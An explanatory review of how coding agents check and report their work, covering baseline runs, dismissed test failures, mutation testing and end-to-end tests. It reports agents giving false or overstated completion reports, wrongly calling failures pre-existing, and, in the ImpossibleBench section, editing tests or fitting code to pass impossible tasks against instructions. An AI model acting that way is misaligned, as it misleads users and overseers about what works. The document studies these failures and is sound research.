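An agent's claim that a failure is unrelated to its change is often plausible. *Stuck on Red?* (2026) looked at streaks of failed runs on GitHub's CI service and found that more than a quarter started and ended on the same commit, so the runs began to pass again without a code change. In a sample of 100 streaks, those that ended on the same commit mostly came from the automated workflow or its infrastructure, typically a network problem or an outside service. Streaks that ended on a new commit most often involved failing tests. The claim is therefore more likely to be true when a job couldn't reach a server than when a test got the wrong answer, although the sample also included tests that failed and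 then passed on unchanged code.

Part of the check is easy to automate. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) describes a repair agent at Google that starts work only after a filter has removed tests that were already failing in the repository and tests known to be flaky, so the agent doesn't have to identify either kind. The filter doesn't determine who caused the older failures, so somebody still has to do step 4.

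### One true explanation and one false one

In *ANTE*, Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to predict the result of each action before taking it. In one test task, a trained agent had to fix a bug in Requests, a Python library for communicating with websites. Uploads crashed when a request's method name contained a certain kind of text. After writing a fix, the agent saw failing tests. It ran the tests without its change and found that 13 still failed, all because an outside website was returning "service unavailable" errors. It concluded that its change had introduced no new failures.

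The conclusion was right. All six tests of the fix and all 56 tests of existing behaviour passed in the final grading. The task also started from the developers' code, so no earlier agent session could have caused the failures.

A comparison agent, which had not learned to make predictions, attempted the same task. It traced its fix as the code ran, decided that the tracing was at fault, and wrote, "Regardless, the core fix is clear." It then submitted the fix, saying it matched the library developers' own change. None of the six tests of the fix passed, and 11 of the 56 existing tests failed. Network trouble might explain some of the 11 failures, but the fix clearly didn't work. This agent blamed its own check rather than an older fault, but like an agent that calls a failure pre-existing without a baseline run, it accepted a convenient explanation that it could have tested.

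Another comparison agent did accept responsibility. It recorded in its notes that its fix had broken 43 tests, and later wrote of one error, "That IS caused by my change." It then found that its edits had vanished, possibly because of `git stash`, a command that temporarily sets changes aside, and it ran out of steps before it had repaired the code. The risk of losing edits this way is a good reason to do the baseline run in a separate copy of the code.

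An agent can also be responsible for fixing a failure that predates its change. Zeng and colleagues describe a run in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was upgrading PDAL, a library for three-dimensional scan data, and had to make it behave as documented. The agent saw its program return "not a number" where the documentation called for 0. It accepted the result because the previous release's code did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left.

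### How often agents check

Wang and colleagues sorted dismissals into those that a baseline run supported, those that nobody had verified, and those that the agent's own log contradicted. They report that 23 of 321 (7.2%) were supported but don't divide the other 298 between the remaining two groups, so the share of dismissals that were false is unknown. Tencent's own model, Hunyuan 4 Preview, dismissed the failure in 44 of the 46 stages it ended with a failing test, and it had checked five of those dismissals.

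Even the 23 supported claims don't fully clear the agent, because from the second stage onwards the baseline included its own earlier work.

Many dismissals may still have been right. Stages with a failing self-test passed the hidden tests of new behaviour nearly as often as the others, so a failing self-test was only weak evidence that the new feature didn't work. This result is little guide to older behaviour, though, which is usually the behaviour in question when an agent calls a failure pre-existing.

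The published rates also show that dismissals account for a small share of the failed stages. The ten agents went through 2,630 stages, and 1,304 of those failed the hidden tests of new behaviour. About 200 of the 1,304 (15%) had ended with a failing self-test, and about 920 (70%) with a passing one. An agent that investigated every failing test it saw would still have missed most of its faults.

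Agents failed to notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage, and the figure was at least 90% for every agent. When they did notice the error, they often fixed it, repairing it in 34 of 50 stages.

Agents hardly changed how they worked after a failure. The nine agents that ran in Claude Code made 4% to 18% more tool calls in a stage that followed a failed one, and Claude Opus 5.5 used about 15% of its calls for testing whether or not the previous stage had failed. In 713 of the stages that followed a failed one, agents finished with a passing self-test, but the hidden tests of new behaviour passed in only 24.5% of those 713.

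### Reports that the work is complete

An agent's final report covers the whole job, whereas a dismissal concerns one failing test. The report is often all that a user reads. Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label 2,157 final reports from Multi-step SWE without telling it which model had written each one or whether the step had passed. It labeled the reports from failed steps as follows:

| Final report | Share of failed steps |
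|---|---|
| Says the step is complete and names no shortcoming | 52% |
| Names a failing check, missing feature or other defect | 26% |
| Gives the time limit as a reason for stopping | 3% |
| No final report | 19% |

The agents that named a defect were honest about it, but they stopped with a median of 66 minutes left. Only 12% of all failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit.

On average, an agent's report that it had completed a step was weak evidence of success. Agents failed 65% of all steps and 57% of those they reported as complete without naming a shortcoming. The models differed considerably. Opus 5.5's failure rate fell from 43% overall to 26% when it reported completion, while Grok 4.7's fell only from 86% to 82%. Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 also named shortcomings in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, compared with at most 37% for the other models.

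Some of the reports were inaccurate because the agent could not have known that its code would fail. About a fifth of the steps ask for faster code, but the required speedup is set in the hidden grader, where the agent can't see it. An agent can write a correct and much faster program, say so, and still fail the step.

In other cases the agent had evidence of the defect but disregarded it. While building a mail server, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the arguments in a command for moving messages. The reversed order contradicted the official standard, which was in its workspace, but matched a test the agent had written. While moving a program from Python 2 to Python 3.14, Fable 5.1 ran a type checker that flagged 11 methods, and it judged all 11 acceptable. Zeng and colleagues say that agents disregarded such evidence in many failures, but they give no count.

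*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured the same problem, which it calls false success, mostly outside programming. In a false success, the agent claims to have completed a task but the system's records show otherwise. The customer-service runs used models from late 2025 and early 2026, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The coding agents, which operated personal apps such as email and payments, used much older models, such as GPT-4o.

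| Setting | Failed runs | False success |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 393 | 45% |
| Retail customer service | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom customer service | 442 | 3% |
| Coding agents operating personal apps | 1,879 | 75.8% |

The last row includes only failed runs in which the agent explicitly recorded success or failure. It leaves out 3,120 runs that ended without either, so its three-quarters rate of false claims doesn't apply to all failures. In customer service, the rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

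The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer could also check whether the problem was solved. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, since telecom was the only such setting and differed from the others in other ways.

The best evidence from everyday programming comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which used SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. In a random sample of 435 work reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support, and 100 contained two or more. The 37% is a share of all reports, including those on successful work, so it can't be compared directly with the shares of failures above.

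To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues separately collected 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. They sorted these into four categories with eleven subtypes, and a claim could belong to more than one category.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", after the agent pushed its work to a branch that the pull request didn't use |
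| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | "All clean", from code-checker output that the agent had filtered down to a count of files checked |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Blaming one audio component for silence without testing it separately |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Production "deployed and healthy", based on a health check of the previous version |

In the largest category, the agent had left part of the job undone (110 claims), missed a condition it had promised to handle (71), or treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked (56). In one example of the last kind, a plugin passed a 19-millisecond test against a stand-in for the real program. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the next attempt.

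In most of the cases described, the agent had done real work and run real checks, but claimed more than they established. None of the eleven subtypes specifically covers calling a failing test pre-existing. The closest is the unsupported causal explanation, with 25 claims. The percentages describe only errors that users caught and agents admitted, and a false claim that a failure is unrelated to the agent's changes may be harder to catch than a feature that visibly doesn't work.

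Fixing the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long disputes raised the average.

### Laurenzo's report on Claude Code

The best-known complaint about agents disowning failures is an issue that Stella Laurenzo, a director in the chipmaker AMD's AI group, filed on Claude Code's GitHub page on 2 April 2026. She wrote that the tool had become unusable for complex engineering since its February updates. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, she analysed 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 sessions. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that the agent went from reading code an average of 6.6 times before an edit to reading it twice.

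Laurenzo also used a hook, a script that the harness runs automatically at a fixed moment. Hers searched the agent's text for telltale phrases when the agent tried to stop. Knowledge Space's *Agent Scope Evasion* reports 173 matches in 17 days. Of these, 73 disowned a problem, with phrases such as "not caused by my changes". Another 40 were requests for permission to continue, 18 were signs of stopping early, and 42 fell into two other categories.

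Claw Times reports no matches before 8 March and about ten a day afterwards. The earlier zero is evidence of a sudden change in the agent's behaviour only if Laurenzo's hook was already running or she had searched her older logs for the same phrases. A hook records nothing before it is installed, and it is unclear when she installed hers.

Laurenzo's hook is good evidence that agents deny causing failures in real work, but it can't reliably show how often those denials are false or whether they became more common. A phrase search can't distinguish a true "existing issue" from a false one, and only baseline runs could have settled how many of the 73 were false. The count of 173 matches also isn't adjusted for how much work the agent did, and a busy fortnight would produce more matches than a quiet one.

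Laurenzo's analysis had raised a February change that hid the model's reasoning from the screen. Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team replied on the issue and on the discussion site Hacker News that the change affected only the display, not how much the model reasoned.

Later in April, Anthropic acknowledged that users had been right about a decline in quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline to three product changes.

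| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to keep its text short | 16 to 20 April | Scores fell by 3% on one evaluation |

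The bug had got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the company's own use of the product.

Anthropic's account doesn't mention Laurenzo or disowned failures, and given their dates, the three changes it describes explain little of what she reported. The instruction to write less came two weeks after her complaint. If her 17 days began on 8 March, they ended on 24 March, before the bug appeared. The lower reasoning effort started four days before the first matches, but it would have affected her only if she used the default setting. She dated the decline to February, before any of the three changes.

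Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, concluded from the postmortem that the models were not to blame. That conclusion fits the three changes, but it leaves open whether agents dismiss test failures because of the model or the harness. FeatureArc can't separate the two effects, because nine of its ten agents ran in Claude Code.

### Does "rationalise" fit?

To rationalise a failure is to see evidence of a fault and then find a reason to disregard it. This describes some of the logs fairly well. The agent that blamed its own tracing in the Requests task had a reason to doubt its fix and submitted it anyway, and another saw 11 type-checker warnings and accepted them. Advani uses the word for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which wrote reasons why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Its reasoning in these cases averaged 1,274 characters, compared with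 486 for other models. This compares Qwen only with other models, so it doesn't show that Qwen reasoned more when its claims were false.

Other false claims came with no visible reasoning. In another Hacker News comment, Cherny, posting as bcherny, described five transcripts in which Claude Code invented facts such as a version number. The model produced no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, while its claims were correct in the turns where it reasoned at length. Those inventions look more like careless guesses than rationalisations.

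Plain error explains far more of the evidence. An agent can't explain away a fault it hasn't noticed, and on FeatureArc, agents missed about 95% of their earlier faults. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that coding agents typically made their decisive error around the seventh step, and that it became visible about ten steps later. In one run, a command to enter the repository failed without an error message. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong directory and got its first error at step 23. Any progress report before then would have been false without being an excuse.

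When an agent makes a false claim by mistake, though, it has often failed to check, because much of the evidence was available to it. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and work logs, with a procedure based on their categories for checking each claim. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when they simply asked it to find any. Most of these claims could therefore be detected from the records, but the result doesn't show that the reporting agents had noticed the contradictions when they wrote the reports.

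In 26% of failed steps, the agent named a defect and left it unfixed. Early stopping best explains these cases, because an agent that accurately lists what doesn't work isn't rationalising the failure. Early stopping explains less clearly why an agent would also say that the work is complete, unless the agent believes it is.

Training incentives could explain all of these habits. If training rewards code that works and answers that sound finished, but never checks the model's report of its work, it does little to teach the model to describe its failures accurately. Yang and colleagues cite this explanation from earlier work but did not test it. They also cite a model trained to simulate the output of software tools, which learned to insert assurances of success. This raised its scores from a model judge without making it more accurate. Rewards can therefore produce this kind of behaviour,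 but it is still a guess that they did so in coding agents.

The simplest way to separate these explanations is to do the missing baseline run for every dismissed failure. If agents call failures they caused "pre-existing" as often as they do old ones, the label doesn't help distinguish the two. Researchers could then show the agent the baseline result before it writes its report. An agent that lacked the information should withdraw a false claim, while one that is rationalising should find another reason to ignore the test. Advani's telecom result is weak evidence for missing information, because a customer who can see that the phone still doesn't work can say so.

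Researchers could test for self-serving excuses more precisely by keeping the code and the failing test the same and changing only the name on the earlier commits. If an agent excuses the failure more readily when the commits carry its name, ignorance can't explain the difference. To study early stopping, researchers could tell agents to keep working until the time limit and count how many of the named defects they fix.

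Testing the incentive explanation requires training models on the same tasks but rewarding their reports differently. Yang and colleagues suggest that the scoring should distinguish between overstated, accurate and overly cautious reports of identical work. Otherwise, a model could avoid every false claim by saying as little as possible.

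## Can tests that agents write protect the code?

An agent's own tests can catch later changes that break working code, but they seldom reveal a fault in the code the agent has just written. An agent that misreads a request tends to write both the code and the tests to fit the misreading, so the tests pass. If those tests stay in the project, they then protect the mistake, because they fail when somebody corrects it.

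Coding agents often write tests. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests from the better-known projects in the AIDev dataset. The share that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Codex accounts for most of the rise, going from 31% in May to 58% in July, while Devin stayed at around a third. The study identified tests by file name, so these figures don't show what the tests check. People include tests about as often. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found tests in 42.9% of pull requests with signs of agent use and 40.0% of those without.

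### How a misreading passes its own test

Suppose the owner of a shop that has never charged tax asks an agent to "add 8% tax to each order, rounded to the nearest cent". The owner wants the tax calculated on the order's total, but the agent rounds the tax on each item and adds up the results. For three items at $1.05 each, the tax on the $3.15 total is 25.2 cents, which rounds to 25 cents. The agent rounds 8.4 cents per item to 8 cents and charges 24 cents.

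The agent now writes a test with those three items. It may work out the expected answer from its own reading of the request or copy it from the code's output, but either way it writes 24 cents. The table compares this test with two others the agent could have written.

| Test | Old code (no tax) | Agent's code | Corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item at $1.00, tax should be 8 cents | fail | pass | pass |
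| Three items at $1.05, tax should be 24 cents | fail | pass | fail |
| Three items at $1.05, tax should be 25 cents | fail | fail | pass |

The one-item test is correct, but it passes under either rounding rule. The 24-cent test expects the wrong result. Only the 25-cent test would expose the mistake, and an agent that wrote it would see it fail and have to decide whether the code or the test was wrong. This kind of circularity helps explain why passing the agents' own tests was such weak evidence on BOBA-Bench.

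### How often tests lock in a fault

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured what happens when a model writes tests for code that is already faulty. They planted small faults, one at a time, in and around the functions changed by 145 merged pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and a model could write at least one test that caught it.

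Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to make it pass. It saw the faulty version and the code from before the pull request, but never the correct version. The researchers ran each of the 16,416 resulting tests on both the faulty and the correct code.

| Effect of the test | Faulty code | Correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
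| Locks in the fault | pass | fail | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Reveals the fault | fail | pass | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Doesn't distinguish the versions | pass | pass | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Is wrong about both | fail | fail | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The model-written tests required faulty behaviour 3.5 to 6.5 times as often as they revealed a fault. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the model wrote a test that required that error.

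The model wrote every test in the study for code with a fault that the existing suite had missed. The share of tests that protect a fault should therefore be much lower than 8% to 17% in ordinary work, where much of the code is correct. However, tools that generate tests normally keep only the ones that pass, which would discard every test that revealed a fault. Among the tests that passed on the faulty code, 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas protected the fault.

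These tests tended to stay harmful once they were in the suite. Charoosaei and colleagues put each fault back into later versions of the project, and 83% to 91% of the tests were still protecting it at the end of the history they studied. Nearly all the rest stopped protecting it because developers had rewritten the faulty code. This persistence is partly a result of the method, since nobody in the simulation ever finds the fault and corrects the test. The projects' own tests later caught the fault for only 36% of these tests in SciPy, 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit, which is more worrying.

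Newer agents make similar mistakes, though the available figure counts runs, not individual tests. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human tests from 225 projects and had Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, write replacements in three runs per project. In 75 of the 675 runs (11.1%), the finished suite still had at least one unsound check. Sometimes the agent had recognised that a behaviour was wrong but still wrote a test that required it. In other runs, the agent loosened a check so far that it no longer verified what the agent had set out to test. Each run produced a whole suite, so the share of individual tests with this problem must be far smaller.

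*TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that an agent's code and tests can be wrong together. Three models filled in 455 missing functions in Python projects, writing tests first and then code, and could revise both for up to ten rounds. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 90.8% of the functions right, GPT-5-mini 78.2% and a small Qwen3-Coder model 59.3%. In most of the failures, the code passed the model's own tests but failed the project's hidden ones.

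Yu and colleagues ran the models' tests from those failures on the correct code. Some suites passed there too, so they were valid but too weak to reveal the fault, like the one-item test. Others failed, as the 24-cent test would.

Models write more useful tests when they have independent information about what the code should do. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a model received a description of each bug and the patch that fixed it, and its tests caught 20 of 29 real bugs. The projects' general tests caught only 5, but developers had written those without these bugs in mind. The comparison therefore supports asking an agent for a test whenever somebody has diagnosed a bug, though it doesn't show that models write better tests than people.

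### Requiring a new test to fail first

One fix is to run each new test on both the old and the new code, and to accept it only if it fails on the old code and passes on the new. SWE-bench identifies its fail-to-pass tests the same way. This check removes vacuous tests, which pass whatever the code does. Weaker agents write a lot of these. When Yan and Kjolstad had two model judges review the runs on TensorBench, the judges flagged vacuous tests at a rate of 25.5% for Qwen3 and 17.9% for Gemini 3.1.

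But the check can't catch a misreading. In the tax example, all three tests fail on the old code because it charges no tax. The check then accepts the 24-cent test because it passes on the agent's code, and rejects the 25-cent test because it fails.

This seems to be normal when a change adds something new. Charoosaei and colleagues found that, in 99.8% of the cases they could compare, the behaviour that the fault-protecting tests accepted as correct hadn't existed before the pull request. Nearly all of these tests would therefore have failed on the old code, as the check requires.

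A test can also fail on the old code just because it calls a function that doesn't exist yet, as happened in the pylint task. Such a failure means very little, so somebody has to read the error message and confirm that the test failed for the expected reason.

Agents usually write tests too late for this check to be routine. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* traced the steps behind 5,439 patches that edited tests. In 52.0% of them, the agent wrote all the tests after its last necessary code edit, and in another 31.3% it wrote tests in the same step as that edit and none before. In only 16.7% did it write a test before that edit. An agent can still run a late test on a saved copy of the old code, so these figures don't show how many tests the agents checked. But across 18 models, those that more often wrote tests before the fix were also more likely to see a test go from failing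 to passing.

The most serious limit is that the check doesn't apply to tests that guard against regressions, because they test behaviour that already works and so should pass on the old code.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Somebody has to break the code on purpose to find out whether a test of working behaviour can fail. Mutation testing automates this. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, and puts one small fault in each, such as a plus swapped for a minus or a changed number. It then runs the test suite on every mutant. The suite catches a mutant if at least one test fails.

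mutation score = mutants caught ÷ mutants tested

In the tax example, one mutant might charge 9%, and another might tax only the first item in an order. The one-item test catches the higher rate but misses the other fault, because its order has only one item. The 24-cent test catches both, so it gets a perfect score even though it expects a wrong result, because mutation testing treats the current code as correct. A high score shows that the tests will detect changes to the code, as regression tests must, but it doesn't show that the code is right.

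Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *TestSuiteBench* by scoring tests against finished programs that the agents couldn't see. They asked six agents to write a complete test suite for each of 165 command-line programs, working from a detailed description. Only valid tests, meaning those that passed on the real program, could earn points. Each program had an average of 74 mutants, each of which broke a single requirement. In separate runs, the agents built the programs from the same descriptions.

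| Model | Valid tests | Mutants caught | Reference tests passed by the program it built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

The agents were much better at building these programs than at testing them. Few of the stronger agents' tests were wrong, but their suites left a lot unchecked, often combinations of inputs. For example, the program ast-grep has a search command that accepts several files, and one mutant ignored every file after the first. Opus 5 caught the fault by testing the command with two files, but GPT-5.6 Sol missed it because it only tested the command with one.

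When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the real program, its share of valid tests rose to 98.4%, but it caught only 38.1% of the mutants, almost the same as before. Uncertainty about the correct behaviour therefore doesn't explain the low scores. On 30 programs, replacing the researchers' description with the developers' own, poorer documentation cut Sol's score from 25.5% to 4.0%. Most everyday requests are probably closer to the developers' documentation, or even less detailed.

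A suite with a mutation score of 55.5% wouldn't necessarily miss nearly half of all real regressions, because Egashira and colleagues made their mutants narrow, and 73% of them fail exactly one test in the reference suite. A broader regression would fail more tests. The reference suite also catches every mutant by design, so the results don't show how well human testers would have done.

Pasternak and colleagues compared the human-written test suites of 240 projects, each up to 10,000 lines, with new suites that Codex, Claude Code and Cursor each wrote. All three agents' suites caught more mutants on average than the human ones. The agents could read the working code, and the mutants were simple changes, such as a flipped comparison. The agents' advantage was smaller on larger projects. On those with 5,000 to 10,000 lines, only Claude Code was still far ahead, and Codex did about as well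 as the human suites.

Much of the advantage came from writing more tests. Claude Code typically wrote over seven times as many as the human developers. Each of its tests covered 2.2 lines of code, compared with 8.5 for a human test and 11.6 for a Codex test. Some of Claude Code's tests were useless, since it also had the highest average share of tests that still passed after the researchers emptied the functions under test. In 55.7% of the separate Codex runs, the agent never measured which code its tests missed.

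The two studies are reasonably consistent. Agents are good at recording what a working program does, but worse at working out from a description everything that could go wrong. A record of current behaviour helps catch regressions as long as that behaviour is correct. An agent is therefore much better placed to write tests for an established module before changing it than for a feature it has just created.

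Mutation testing also has practical limits. It requires running the relevant tests for every mutant, and some mutants can't be caught because they behave exactly like the original. In Charoosaei and colleagues' study, a model given eight attempts failed to write a test that caught the mutant for 59% of those that had survived the existing suites in SciPy and Qiskit, and for 28% in pandas. Some of these mutants were harmless and others were just hard to catch, and no general method can tell them apart. Agents rarely try mutation testing unprompted. Even Opus 5 did so on only 33 of the 165 programs in TestSuiteBench.

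### Flaky tests

Flaky tests also weaken a suite, because their random failures make real failures easier to dismiss. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) scanned Python test files from agents' and humans' pull requests for patterns that often cause flakiness. It found 0.41 per file for agents and 0.30 for humans. Most of the difference came from agents' greater use of random values and files on disk. The agents' files also tested more kinds of edge case. For example, 27.7% of them passed zero as an input, compared with 11.2% of the humans' files.

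This is weak evidence that agents' tests are flakier. A test can read a file or use a random number and still give the same result every time, and the count doesn't adjust for how many tests a file contains. The scanner also missed a common way of writing checks in Python. It recognised checks in only 7% of the human files and 16% of the agents' files, so the two samples may differ in ways other than who wrote them.

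### Changing tests that already exist

An agent can also weaken tests that people have already written, by skipping them, loosening their checks or rewriting the expected results. In ordinary pull requests, though, agents mostly add tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* found that the odds of adding tests were 1.79 times as high when an agent took part, while people working alone more often modified or deleted existing tests. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that, of 472 performance fixes in which agents had changed tests, 56% added new cases, 25% modified existing ones and 19% did both. Only three fixes removed tests.

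Many of those modifications may have been legitimate, but some deserve suspicion. Most of the test files that Codex modified in those fixes were a single project's records of expected output, which Codex had regenerated. A regenerated record contains whatever the new code prints, so if nobody reads the differences, a regression becomes the expected result.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) screened 504 steps by four coding agents for signs of tampering. The agents edited test files in 445 of the steps, as the task required, and removed 101 lines containing checks. They never marked a test to be skipped, and their version of the tests never passed when the original tests failed.

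The TensorBench audit covered all 1,393 runs. Besides vacuous tests, the judges looked for weakened old tests, new tests that never touched the requested feature, and patches that made no real change. For each of five of the seven agents, they judged that at most 1.5% of runs exploited the grading. The rate was 5.4% for Gemini 3.1 and 17.0% for Qwen3, mainly because of vacuous new tests, so neither figure measures how often the agent weakened old tests.

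Agents behave much worse when honest work can't make the tests pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of SWE-bench tasks to contradict the written request, so an agent could pass only by breaking its instructions. GPT-5 was told to leave the tests alone and to stop if it found a flawed one, but it still passed 76% of the tasks in which one expected value was wrong and 54% of those in which two checks contradicted each other. It passed some by editing the tests and others by fitting the code to them.

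Those results date from October 2025 and depended heavily on the conditions. On the tasks with contradictory checks, GPT-5's rate rose from 54% to 66% with looser instructions and fell to 9% when the model could end the task by asking for human help. That option made little difference for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero but also hurt performance on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved that performance and helped most with models that tended to edit tests, but it couldn't stop an agent from fitting its code to a bad test.

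In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks among the benchmark's shorter programming puzzles, while Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. The two low rates are a poor guide to larger projects, because GPT-5 had passed only 2.9% of the puzzles with one wrong value but 76% of the equivalent SWE-bench tasks.

### Changing correct code to satisfy a bad test

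When an agent fits its code to a wrong test, the test harms the code. Fable 5 did this in the lkml project when it put back a colon to pass two outdated tests. The error seems uncommon under ordinary conditions. Yu and colleagues counted it together with the reverse error, discarding a valid test to suit faulty code. The two made up 3.0% of failures for GPT-5-mini, 4.8% for DeepSeek and 8.1% for Qwen3-Coder, or only about 20 of some 326 failures in all.

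The models in that study could correct their own tests, which helped. When the researchers froze the tests after the first draft and let the models revise only the code, the success rate fell from 78.2% to 70.1% for GPT-5-mini, from 90.8% to 79.6% for DeepSeek and from 59.3% to 57.4% for Qwen3-Coder. Making every test read-only would therefore protect the existing tests but also prevent the agent from fixing mistakes in the tests it wrote.

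A reasonable compromise is to let the agent revise tests it wrote for the current request but require a person to approve changes to older ones. This works only if someone checks the new tests before the next request. Otherwise, when the shop makes its next request, the 24-cent test will count as an older test, and the agent will need approval to change it even though it expects the wrong tax.

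## What do end-to-end tests catch and miss?

End-to-end tests can catch faults that appear only when the parts of a program run together, but they miss whatever they don't check. Agents wrote hundreds of browser tests for Zabriskie, a social app for live-music fans, and still shipped a page with a black banner and cards that nobody could click. Agents have done better on projects that already had a large test suite, partly because those projects also clearly defined the right answer.

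### What they exercise and what they cost

Suppose a shop's checkout page sends the gift card number to the server in a field called `card`, but the server reads it from a field called `code`. Unit tests of the page and of the server can both pass, because each test uses the field name from its own side. An end-to-end test that pays with a gift card and checks the receipt for the deduction would fail. The test also uses the real browser, database and login system, which unit tests usually replace with simple stand-ins.

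Setting all of that up takes time. Agents built Zabriskie's features and tests, and its developer, Christopher Meiklejohn, has written almost none of the code. His *The Test Suite Was the Incident* reports that by June 2026, each CI run compiled the server, created an empty database, loaded sample data and ran the browser tests in eight parallel groups. Each group also replayed more than 900 migrations, which are scripts that change a database's structure or contents. A full run took about 13 minutes from start to finish, but the 168 runs he counted on one night used an average of 70 minutes of machine time each.

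The sample data, known as fixtures, needs upkeep as the app changes. A test can also fail at random in more ways, since a page can load slowly or an outside service can go down.

### 154 tests and no post

Users of the app Zabriskie search for an album, write something about it and post it to a shared feed. In *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, Meiklejohn (2026) recounts that Claude Code had written 154 end-to-end tests for the app by March 2026. They included 33 tests for groups called tour crews and 25 for song battles, but none submitted a post through the page. The 11 tests in the test file for posts checked only that pages appeared on the screen. When other tests needed a post to like or bookmark, they created one by sending data straight to the server.

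That shortcut is common and saves time, but at least one test still has to use the form. The missing test would fill in the form, submit it, reload the feed and check that the post appears with the right text. Reloading matters because a page can display a new post that the server never saved.

Claude wrote tests for whatever it had just built, and it had built the posting feature weeks earlier. The project's instructions required a test for every new user-facing behaviour. Claude wrote another 113 tests after that rule was added, but none were for posting. The rule arguably didn't require one, since posting was no longer new.

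The tests had a gap in their coverage of posting, but Meiklejohn doesn't report that posting ever broke. A change to the login checks on every page broke other things, and the existing tests caught some of those failures.

A different fault did reach users. Meiklejohn had asked for a report on how much of the server's code the tests ran, and the agent added a tool to the production server to measure this. The tool crashes any program compiled without measurement support, and the production server had been compiled without it, so the site went down. Starting the exact version meant for release and loading one page would have exposed the fault. More browser tests wouldn't have helped if they had run on a version compiled with measurement support.

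### 543 passing tests and a broken page

*Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an agent's redesign of Zabriskie's festival pages in early May. The test suite finished with 543 passes and no failures, and the agent's screenshots looked fine. Meiklejohn merged the change, opened the live site and saw at once that it was broken.

| Fault | Cause | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
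| The banner was solid black | A wrongly encoded colour in an image | Compare the banner with an approved picture |
| Cards couldn't be clicked | A reused component dropped the click action | Click a card and check that the festival's page opens |
| The layout was wrong | The agent stacked two boxes where the design had one | Compare the page with the design |

The click test is the easiest to write and the least likely to give a false alarm. It checks the connection between the card and the page, which could be missing even if each works alone. End-to-end tests are meant to catch this kind of fault.

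The other two faults are harder to catch automatically. Software can compare a screenshot with an approved one, but a redesign makes the approved screenshot obsolete, so somebody has to approve a new one first. The agent looked at its own screenshot and accepted it. A test could also check that the banner's colour is valid, but its author would have to anticipate that mistake.

It took five more pull requests to deliver what the first was supposed to. Meiklejohn also had hooks that forced the agent to run the browser tests before sending code to the shared repository, but running the tests doesn't help when none of them clicks the card.

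### 49 failed runs in one night

In June, Zabriskie had the opposite problem. Tests kept failing on pull requests that hadn't caused the failures.

About half the suite used the same sample user, `e2etester`. A test of a concert statistics card needed this user to have attended a show, so its setup added an attendance. Another test checked that the same show had exactly one attendee. The extra attendee made that test fail every time, although both features worked. If the test had created its own show, no other test could have changed the count. Meiklejohn has since made it a rule that a test must create any data relationship it depends on.

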